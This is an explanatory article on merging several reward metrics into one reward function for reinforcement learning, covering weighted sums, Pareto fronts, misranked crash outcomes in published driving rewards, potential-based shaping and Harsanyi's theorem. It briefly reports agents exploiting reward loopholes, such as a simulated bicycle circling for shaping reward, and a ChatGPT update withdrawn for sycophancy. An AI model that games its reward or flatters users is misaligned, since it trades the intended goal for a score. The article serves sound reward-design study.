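# Combining several reward metrics into one aligned reward function in reinforcement learning

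## What is a combined reward, and when is it aligned?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a person gives the result a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Most applications have several goals. A car should reach its destination quickly without hitting anyone, and an assistant should answer questions correctly and concisely. Designers usually measure each goal separately and then merge the measurements into one score, called the combined reward. Even when each measurement is sensible, the combined reward can favour behaviour that nobody wanted.

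### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each action possible in the current situation, and the system draws one. A trajectory is one complete run. A reward function gives a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Many designers also discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

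Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this objective as J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its return. For example, in Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a system moves through a grid and receives −1 for every move until it reaches a goal square. The return is then minus the number of moves, so the policy with the highest expected return reaches the goal in the fewest moves on average.

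Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt and complete response form one trajectory, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. The score usually applies to the whole response, and designers normally leave out the discount.

### From a list of scores to one number

Suppose the designers of an assistant care about correctness, brevity and politeness. Correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I do not know" and −1 for a wrong answer, while brevity and politeness each range from 0 to 1. Each metric is a reward component, and the components kept separate form a vector reward, r = (r₁, …, rₙ). A right answer that is polite but rather long might receive (1, 0.3, 0.9).

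A list of scores does not always determine which policy is better. One policy may score higher on correctness and another on brevity. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that choosing between them then requires information about priorities. The usual way to add this information is a scalarization, which is any rule that turns the list of scores into one number. The weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, is by far the most common scalarization and gives each component a fixed weight.

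The table gives invented average scores for four policies the assistant might follow, and each policy's total under three sets of weights (listed in the order correctness, brevity, politeness).

| Policy | Correctness | Brevity | Politeness | Total at 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total at 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
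| Terse | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Courtly | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Rambling | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The rambling policy is worse than the thorough one on all three components, so nobody who values them has a reason to pick it. The other three policies make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one component without getting worse on another. The policies and their scores are the same in all three columns, and only the weights change. The thorough policy has the highest combined reward under the first set of weights, the terse one under the second, and the courtly one under the third.

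Only the proportions between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) therefore counts n weights as n − 1 free choices. Choosing the weights is still hard. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which a system must land a small craft between two flags, the reward adds up eight weighted features. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that the default weights differ so widely in scale that equal weighting does not work.

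The weighted sum is popular largely because it gives the same result whether designers weight the components at every step and then add up the steps, or add up each component over the whole run and then weight the totals. This reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward, so existing training algorithms work unchanged. Other scalarizations generally lack this property. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a non-linear rule has to operate on the accumulated returns rather than the reward at each step, which complicates the algorithms.

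### Complementary, redundant and conflicting metrics

One metric is seldom enough, because leaving out the others amounts to giving them a weight of zero. An assistant trained only on brevity would do best by saying nothing, and one trained only on correctness would have no reason to prefer two lines to ten pages. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from driving, where a reward that counts progress towards the destination but omits the passengers' experience can produce a car that accelerates and brakes harshly.

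Metrics are complementary when each detects failures that the others miss. A program that compares answers with a known solution will pass a correct answer that insults the user, and a politeness score will stay high for a courteous answer that gives a wrong date. Knox and colleagues give an example from road testing in California, where companies report each collision and how far their cars travel between disengagements (moments when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over). A cautious safety driver who intervenes early makes the disengagement figure worse and the collision figure better. Together, the two figures give a somewhat clearer picture of safety than either alone.

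Redundant metrics measure the same outcome twice. If the assistant's designers added a fourth component that penalised filler words, the brevity and filler components would both penalise every needless phrase, and the real weight on length would exceed the weight assigned to brevity. Overlap is often partial, which makes it awkward to remove. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a driving reward penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties count damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. In programming tasks, metrics can also overlap because one depends on another. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, combines seven components for code, including whether the program compiles, runs and passes all the tests. A program cannot pass the tests without running, or run without compiling,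 so one syntax error loses all three rewards.

Two metrics conflict when, among the policies the system could actually follow, a gain on one means a loss on the other. For example, politeness conflicts with brevity because polite phrasing adds words. Whether an improvement requires such a loss depends on the starting policy. Moving from the rambling policy to the thorough one improves all three scores in the table, but on the Pareto front, improving any score lowers at least one other. Conflicting metrics can still be worth combining. Correctness and brevity conflict for many questions but are also complementary, and this combination is the usual reason a designer needs weights.

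### Ranking trajectories and ranking gambles

A reward function ranks trajectories from highest return to lowest. People also have preferences over trajectories, and the natural test of a reward function is whether its ranking matches theirs. Shi and Knox call a reward function human-aligned when it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Under the stricter definition in Knox's slides, a perfectly aligned reward function must also rank probability distributions over outcomes (gambles) as the person concerned would.

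The addition matters because a policy can produce both good and bad trajectories. The same assistant will answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, so choosing between two policies means choosing between two mixtures of trajectories. Training compares these mixtures by their average return, which depends on the size of each trajectory's return, not just on how the trajectories rank.

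*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example with three possible trajectories: a safe trip with a return of 10, a car that stays parked with 0, and a crash with −50. Anyone would put them in that order. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so this reward function ranks it above the parked car. Knox uses the same numbers and marks this ranking as a mismatch with the human ordering, even though the reward function orders the three individual outcomes correctly.

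Knox and colleagues turned this into a general test. It compares a safe default B with a gamble that leads to a good outcome C with probability p and a bad outcome A otherwise. The test finds the p at which the two are worth the same: G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A), where G is the return. In the driving example p is 5/6, so the reward function favours setting off as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. A designer who would accept one crash in a thousand trips would have to set the reward for a crash to −9,990, which would leave the order of the three outcomes unchanged.

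The assistant has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose it can either guess or say "I do not know", and both replies are equally long and polite. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I do not know" 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected correctness score of p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. Someone asking about a drug dose may want the assistant to be 90% sure before it answers, which requires a wrong answer to score −9 instead of −1. Raising the weight on correctness does not help, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

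This standard is stricter than requiring the best policy to be good. For an assistant that knew every answer, the best policy would be to answer everything correctly, whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 or 9. The two reward functions agree on that policy but disagree about how to rank assistants that are sometimes unsure, which includes all real ones. Muslimani and colleagues argue on similar grounds that defining alignment by optimal policies is too narrow, particularly when a system learns while in use and its behavior during learning matters. Training also rarely finds the best policy, and the policy it does find depends on how the reward function ranks suboptimal ones.

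This demanding definition is open to fair objections. It assumes that people have a complete and consistent ordering, and it does not specify whose ordering counts. For a car, Knox and colleagues list stakeholders including passengers, manufacturers, regulators and nearby pedestrians. Abel and colleagues (2021) also proved that some orderings over trajectories cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step and not on the history before it. In practice, researchers therefore settle for agreement on a finite sample. Muslimani, Du and colleagues count a reward function as human-aligned if it gives the higher return to the preferred trajectory in every pair that a person has judged. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures partial agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. Perfect agreement on such a sample is a weaker condition than the full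 definition, especially if the sample contains no gambles.

### How rewards train a language model

Rewards for a language model come mainly from human preferences and automatic checks. When no program can check the answer, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. In the standard method, which Shen and colleagues describe, the gap between the two scores predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use that check directly as the reward. The check determines whether an answer is right, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that it does not determine what else to reward or by how much. Developers may also want to reward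 style, consistency or length. For open-ended tasks, some developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. Another language model marks the response on each criterion, and the marks are merged into a single score.

Training then repeats a loop: the model writes responses, each response receives a score, and an update makes responses that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The difference between a response's score and the baseline is its advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. It then scales each difference by how widely the group's scores vary.

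According to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), the standard approach with several reward components is to compute each response's weighted sum and then compare the sums. The update therefore depends only on the total. With weights of 0.4 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.2 for politeness, a correct answer that is long and curt, with component scores of (1, 0, 0), gets a total of 0.4. A fairly short and polite "I do not know", with scores of (0, 0.6, 0.8), also gets 0.4. If both were in the same group, GRPO would give them the same advantage.

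Developers of large models combine rewards in this way. Shen and colleagues report that the training of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 language model, added a length reward with an explicit weight to automatic checks and learned reward models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, says that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" that results from training. The company's signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and it says that defining the right set is difficult.

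### Three separate questions

When a system trained on a combined reward behaves badly, the reward may rank the wrong behaviour highly, or training may have failed to produce the behaviour it ranks highly. A designer can check the ranking before training anything by calculating the total reward for two trajectories, or two gambles, and comparing the result with human judgement. Knox's slides describe this as a perspective from which learning is "not a consideration", and use the term outer alignment for cases where the training procedure is given the right problem, whatever solution it finds.

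The policy that results from training on a reward function has to be determined empirically, because it also depends on the starting model, the limited sample of responses used in training, and when training stops. A well-aligned reward function can still produce a poor policy if the model rarely generates good answers. If the reward function is flawed, the policy can look acceptable because training has not yet produced responses that exploit the flaw.

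A combined reward can lead to a good result without letting anyone explain the choice afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If asked why it did not swerve, a robot with a single score could report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. A robot that kept its objectives separate could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object that the robot had overestimated the risk to the dog, or that so small a risk was worth taking to save the vase. With only the figure 3.451, the owner could not tell whether the robot's prediction or the weight it gave to each objective was wrong.

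## Why can sensible metrics add up to a reward for bad behaviour?

A combined reward can be wrong before any training starts. Training can add problems, since an update that improves one metric can worsen another, but five faults can come from the arithmetic of the reward itself. These would affect even a learner that always found the policy with the highest expected return.

### Weights are exchange rates

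A weighted sum determines how much of one outcome offsets another. In the driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, so five safe trips offset one crash. Setting off therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the crash risk is below 1 in 6.

A car that crashed on one trip in seven would therefore earn more reward by driving than by staying in the garage. Someone who rode in it twice a day would have about two crashes a week. Probably no passenger, insurer or pedestrian would accept that, and no designer would choose it deliberately. But a designer could miss the problem, because a penalty of 50 looks severe next to a gain of 10 until someone works out how many safe trips make up for a crash.

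Some published rewards have stranger weights. Knox and colleagues list those in a 2017 reward for CARLA, a driving simulator: 1 for each metre of progress, −0.00002 for total collision damage and −2 for moving entirely into the opposite lane. At those weights, wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ends the run, and nearly all of the deterrent comes from losing the reward for the remaining distance. A 2020 reward for city driving gave the same penalty, 50, for a collision and for running out of time.

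### Small payments at every step

Rewards given at every step accumulate, and their total can exceed the reward for finishing. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle on a short track. Every ordinary move earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to each earlier move towards the goal, so that it earns 2. The direct route then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, and the run ends. But a move back still earns −1, so a bicycle that keeps going one place forward and one place back gains 1 every two moves for as long as the run lasts. Without discounting or a time limit, that total eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

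Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a discounted return of about 103 and endless rocking about 51, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 106 and 501, so the best policy is to rock forever and never reach the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. As Klassen quotes them, their agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

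Step rewards can favour bad behaviour even without a loop. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and then loses 1 for crashing, so its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0. An assistant that earned 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for each courteous phrase would have the same problem, because ten extra courteous phrases would be worth as much as the right answer.

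### Counting one outcome twice

In the invented assistant example, with weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for brevity and 0.2 for politeness, the thorough policy had a total of 0.74 and the terse policy 0.68. Suppose the designers add a metric that penalises filler words, also with a weight of 0.2, and its scores happen to match the brevity scores exactly. The thorough policy, with a brevity score of 0.3, gains 0.06 and reaches 0.80. The terse policy, with a brevity score of 0.9, gains 0.18 and reaches 0.86. The terse policy now has the higher total because the new metric raised the value of a point of brevity from a third of a point of correctness to two thirds, although nobody decided that brevity should matter more.

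A designer sometimes has to split a metric to remove its overlap with another. For a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car. The designer can then delete the last part, because the repair-cost penalty already covers it. This works only if the designer has noticed the overlap, which a list of weights doesn't show.

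### Raising a metric at the goal's expense

Some metrics measure an outcome people want, and others measure something that usually accompanies it, as keeping to the middle of the road usually accompanies good driving. In 2018 Jaritz and colleagues trained a car for a racing video game, and one of their rewards gave v(cos α − d) at each step, where v is the speed along the track, α the angle between the car's heading and the track's, and d the distance from the middle of the road. But racing drivers cut across the track in a bend to go faster. As an invented example, suppose two cars both point straight along the track. The one in the middle at 100 km/h gets a reward of 100 per step, while the faster one, at 110 km/h and d = 0.2, gets only 110 × 0.8 = 88. Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars missed the best trajectories partly because they kept to the centre.

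A metric can also track the goal closely on most trips but fail on a few kinds of trip. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always stops exactly halfway would average 0.5, and so would one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers say they would much rather use the second.

Two metrics can conflict even when everyone wants both in the reward. Penalising fuel use, for example, discourages acceleration, which sometimes prevents a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that with correct weights, a trade between two outcomes people value raises the total value, and a correctly weighted fuel penalty would hardly affect the number of collisions. Improving a metric that is merely correlated with such an outcome has no value of its own to offset any harm it causes. They call this danger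 Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Their argument is sound but depends on correct weights. If the penalty for a crash only cancels the reward for driving a fraction of a millimetre, saving fuel could cause crashes too.

### A shared feature that vanishes

Policies trained separately on each metric may share a behaviour the designer likes, but a policy trained on the combined reward can lack it. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a small constructed example. From a starting state, the system must move to one of three end states, s₂, s₃ or s₄, and stay there. Each state has three features. One reward counts only the first feature, with weights [1, 0, 0], and the other counts only the second, with weights [0, 1, 0].

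Suppose the features are (1, 0, 1) in s₂, (0, 1, 1) in s₃ and (0.6, 0.6, 0) in s₄. These values are illustrative, but they reproduce the pattern:

- The first reward gives s₂ a score of 1, s₃ a score of 0 and s₄ a score of 0.6, so the system goes to s₂.
- The second reward gives 0, 1 and 0.6, so the system goes to s₃.
- The sum gives 1, 1 and 1.2, so the system goes to s₄.

Both s₂ and s₃ have the third feature, but s₄ lacks it. If the two weights add up to 1, s₄ gets the highest combined reward whenever the weight on the first reward is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the weights don't have to be equal.

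Suppose an assistant is rewarded for completeness and brevity, and its designers also want its answers to include a source. The most complete answer lists its references, and the shortest is just a link, so both include one. A medium-length answer might score fairly well on both metrics without including any source. Designers who had tested completeness and brevity separately would have seen sources both times and had no reason to add a reward component for them.

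The fault can arise only if the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if both rewards lead to the same behaviour on every feature, any weighted average of them does too, because any behaviour with a higher weighted average would have to score higher on at least one of the two rewards.

Whether the loss matters depends on why the feature was there. If completeness and brevity are all that anyone wants, s₄ is the best answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are concerned with rewards that may each be partly wrong, so they treat agreement between two rewards as evidence of what people want. Their method simulates the behaviour each reward produces, then infers rewards that lead to mixtures of the two, which preserves any feature both behaviours share. They tested it only in a small simulated kitchen, and they acknowledge that it would also preserve a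 shared bad habit.

### Rewards in published driving research

Toy cases don't show how often experienced researchers make such mistakes. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including all those they had found in leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began, and some from specialist driving venues. They studied 10 in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers, and applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

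| Check | What the designer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward steer behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank trajectories as people agree they should rank? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash risk does driving stop scoring above parking? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
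| Learnable loopholes | Does a trained system have a bad habit that raises its return? | No blatant case; one subtle one, the racing car that kept to the centre |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome people care about? | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Do two components measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designer tune the reward until the trained policy looked right? | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
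| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the exact reward, discount, ending conditions or step length? | 9 of 10 |

Some of these verdicts involve judgement. The finding on missing attributes, for example, depends on the researchers' own list of what a driving reward should include, an exercise they call highly subjective. For the preference and risk checks, Knox and colleagues instead calculated estimates of the return each reward gives a car that drives well but crashes halfway, one that stays parked and one that arrives safely. One of the ten papers used a task in which collisions were impossible, so the calculations cover nine rewards. The table below gives five of them.

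| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first three rows, a drive that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked. The CARLA reward adds 500 for the 500 metres driven before the impact and subtracts almost nothing for the impact. The motion-planner reward penalises a stationary car at every step for missing its target speed, and over six minutes these penalties add up to far more than the penalty for a collision.

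The junction and crowd rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so for them it makes sense to ask how much risk they allow. At the junction, arriving is worth 1.8 more than waiting and a crash is worth 9.1 less, which makes the break-even risk 1.8/(1.8 + 9.1), or about 1 in 6. A published reward thus has almost the same exchange rate as the invented one. For the crowd task the break-even risk is about 1 in 26. (The crash return in that row follows from the formula Knox and colleagues give. They print −515.71, which does not fit their own risk estimate.)

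Because the routes are only 20 and 40 metres long, those risks amount to a crash every 0.11 km at the junction and every 1.02 km in the crowd. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. The crowd reward is the most cautious of the nine, but under it driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

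The returns are estimates that assume near-ideal driving up to the moment of the crash, no discounting, and a 1 km route where Knox and colleagues had no better information. Most of the papers did discount in training, usually by a factor of 0.99 per step, but this would not have helped, because at ten steps a second a penalty thirty seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its stated size. One of the nine tasks was the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The ten papers studied in depth all date from 2017 to 2020, so the survey does not show how common these faults are in other fields or in later work.

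All nine rewards give safe arrival the highest return, so a perfect learner would drive safely wherever that was possible. The fault would appear when the sensible choice is not to set off, such as in a snowstorm or with a broken sensor. It would also distort any comparison between imperfect policies, the only kind that training on real roads could produce.

### The case for dense rewards, and a safe way to add them

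Designers have a practical reason to use dense rewards, which are given at every step. Muslimani and colleagues note that sparse rewards, such as a single reward on arrival, are easy to understand, but that current algorithms struggle to learn from such infrequent signals. A car that starts by steering at random may never arrive, and so never receive the reward. Dense rewards give it something to learn from on every trip.

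Designers can defend small crash penalties in a similar way. For crossing the junction to break even with waiting at one crash per 2,000 km, roughly the rate implied for the drunk teenagers, the crash penalty would have to offset the gains from 100,000 successful crossings. Each crossing earns 1.8 more than waiting, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. An untrained agent that crashed often would correctly learn not to move, and might never learn anything else.

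Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject the remedy. They argue that the reward specifies what the finished car should do and should not depend on how well the current one drives. A penalty mild enough for a beginner would also be too mild for a better driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty fixed and adding temporary help, which could make the effective weight on collisions start low and rise to its true value as the car improves. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method of this kind by Behboudian and colleagues, which shrinks the shaping reward during training so that, by the end, the best policies are the same as they would be without it.

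Permanent help can be safe too, if it takes a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four places before the goal. With no discount, a move forward still gains an extra 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same total as before the designer added any extra reward.

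The same cancellation happens on every path. Over a run of T steps, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This shifts the return of every policy starting from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result by noting that individual steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

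The CARLA reward shows why the potential must be zero at the end. Its progress reward is nearly potential-based, with the distance covered as the potential, but the car keeps the accumulated reward when the run stops. If the last step subtracted that amount, a crash halfway would return about 1 instead of 501, and a safe arrival about 3 instead of 1,003. The designer would then have to set separate values for arriving and crashing, which the progress reward had made easy to avoid.

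*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is a bad guess or the designer revises it during training. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for runs of unlimited length, potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories that share the same distribution of starting states. Ng and colleagues showed that essentially no other form of shaping is guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the task's dynamics or its original reward.

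It is less certain how much potential-based shaping helps learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several algorithms, it has the same effect as building the potential into the learner's initial estimates of future reward, so a poorly chosen potential gives the learner a poor start. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning depends on the potential chosen. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in speed over ordinary shaping, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. The defence that dense rewards make learning feasible therefore still partly holds. Potential-based shaping removes the excuse for dense rewards that change the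 task, but it is not guaranteed to make a hard task easy.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't fix the underlying reward. If the returns are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying put and −50 for crashing, then setting off still has the higher expected return whenever the crash risk is below 1 in 6, whatever potential is added. An assistant whose reward counts brevity twice still gives terse answers. To use the method, a designer must first write down the true reward and then keep the shaping separate from it. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in depth explicitly separated the two.

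## When can no set of weights express what is wanted?

Better weights or a tidier list of components would fix many of the faults described so far. But sometimes no weights will work, because under every weighting, some other policy scores higher than the one people want.

Suppose an assistant's answers receive 0 to 10 points for completeness and 0 to 10 for brevity, and training could produce three policies. The first writes exhaustive essays and scores (10, 0). The second replies with a single word and scores (0, 10). The third writes a readable paragraph, which most users would prefer, and scores (4, 4). If the weight on completeness is w and the weight on brevity is 1 − w, the first policy totals 10w, the second totals 10(1 − w), and the third totals 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the first two policies always totals at least 5, and no choice of w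 gives the third policy the highest total.

Adjusting the weights more finely does not help. The best policy writes essays at w = 0.51 and single words at w = 0.49. A designer who finds the answers too long and shifts a little weight to brevity will then find them too short, and could spend weeks looking for an intermediate setting that does not exist.

### Convex and non-convex fronts

The reason can be seen on a graph where each policy is a point, with completeness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The weights fix the line's slope, and a higher total moves it outwards, so the best policy is the last point the line touches. The point (4, 4) lies below the line joining (10, 0) to (0, 10). At every slope, the moving line therefore passes (4, 4) before it reaches at least one of those two extremes.

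If the paragraph scored (6, 6), it would lie outside that line and would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A Pareto front that bulges outwards like this is convex, and every policy on it is a best choice under some weights. A non-convex front has a dent. The paragraph scoring (4, 4) is on the front because neither extreme beats it on both scores, but it lies in a dent, so no weights make it the best choice.

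Concave regions of the Pareto front can leave a large share of its policies unreachable by any choice of weights. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark task in which a submarine searches for treasure and must trade the treasure's value against the time taken. The Pareto front contains ten policies, but only four can be optimal under a weighted sum.

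### Balanced on average or balanced every time

Choosing at random between the extremes can beat the paragraph's scores on average, but every user still gets either an essay or a single word. For example, the assistant could toss a fair coin before each answer and write an essay on heads and a single word on tails. Its average scores would be (5, 5), which is higher than the paragraph on both metrics. Mixtures like this fill in the line between the extremes, so a front drawn from average scores has no dents if policies may choose at random.

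No choice of weights makes the coin toss the single best option either. With equal weights, the essays, the single words and every mixture of them total 5, so training need not settle on an even mixture. With any other weights, either all essays or all single words scores highest.

Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on whether people want the average scores to be balanced or the scores of each answer. Suppose the utility of a pair of scores R, meaning how much someone values it, is the lower of the two scores. A designer can average the scores and then take the utility, u(E[R]), or take the utility of each answer and then average, E[u(R)].

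| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Single words | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Paragraphs | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues give one example where the average outcome matters and one where the individual outcome matters. A logistics company makes many deliveries, so it cares about its average delivery time and fuel consumption. A patient choosing between an effective treatment and one with fewer side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. Someone who asks an assistant a question is in the patient's position, while the company paying for the computing time is closer to the logistics company.

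With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. A designer who uses weights never has to choose between them, and may never notice that they can differ when metrics are combined in other ways.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a serious argument for using a weighted sum to combine the welfare of different people, and theiditional reasoning also applies to combining scores. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking does too. It also assumes ex-ante Pareto, the principle that a gamble at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and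 is better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the overall value must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness means that any two options can be compared, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better. Continuity means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

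The central step is easy to follow with metrics in place of people. One gamble gives an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0). Another gives an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each metric averages 5 in both gambles, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good. Writing U for overall value, expected utility theory then gives

½U(10, 10) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(10, 0) + ½U(0, 10).

If U(0, 0) is set at zero, then U(10, 10) = U(10, 0) + U(0, 10). Having both is worth exactly the sum of having each alone, so U cannot include a bonus for balance.

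Anyone who wants such a bonus must reject a premise, and which one depends on the kind of balance they want. A person who values each answer by its lower score rates the first gamble at 5 and the second at 0, and so rejects ex-ante Pareto. A person who takes the lower of the two average scores rates both gambles at 5 and accepts ex-ante Pareto. But this person rates essays and single words at 0 each and an even mixture of them at 5. That violates independence, which implies that mixing two equally good options should not produce a better one.

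Absolute priorities conflict with continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Representing such preferences requires two numbers, with the second breaking ties in the first.

Ex-ante Pareto is easier to give up for metrics than for people. For people, it expresses the idea that only individuals' interests matter, but metrics such as completeness and brevity have no interests. The same reader experiences both, and a one-word answer to somebody else does not make up for an unreadable essay. Rejecting continuity has worse consequences. A car that gave safety strict priority over everything else would never leave the garage if staying there were perfectly safe, because every trip carries some risk of a crash. Most people who say that safety comes first probably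 mean that only a very large gain elsewhere can justify a small loss of safety, and a large finite penalty can express that.

A designer can also keep all the premises and still choose the paragraph, because the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of utilities, which need not be proportional to the raw scores. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss an objection of this kind from the economist Amartya Sen, using the square root as one example of a utility function that favours equal shares. If each score is worth its square root, the first few points matter most. The essays and the single words are then each worth √10, about 3.2, while the paragraph is worth √4 + √4 = 4. Equal weights now select the paragraph, but only if the designer applies the square root to the final scores of each answer.

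### What an ordinary reward function can express

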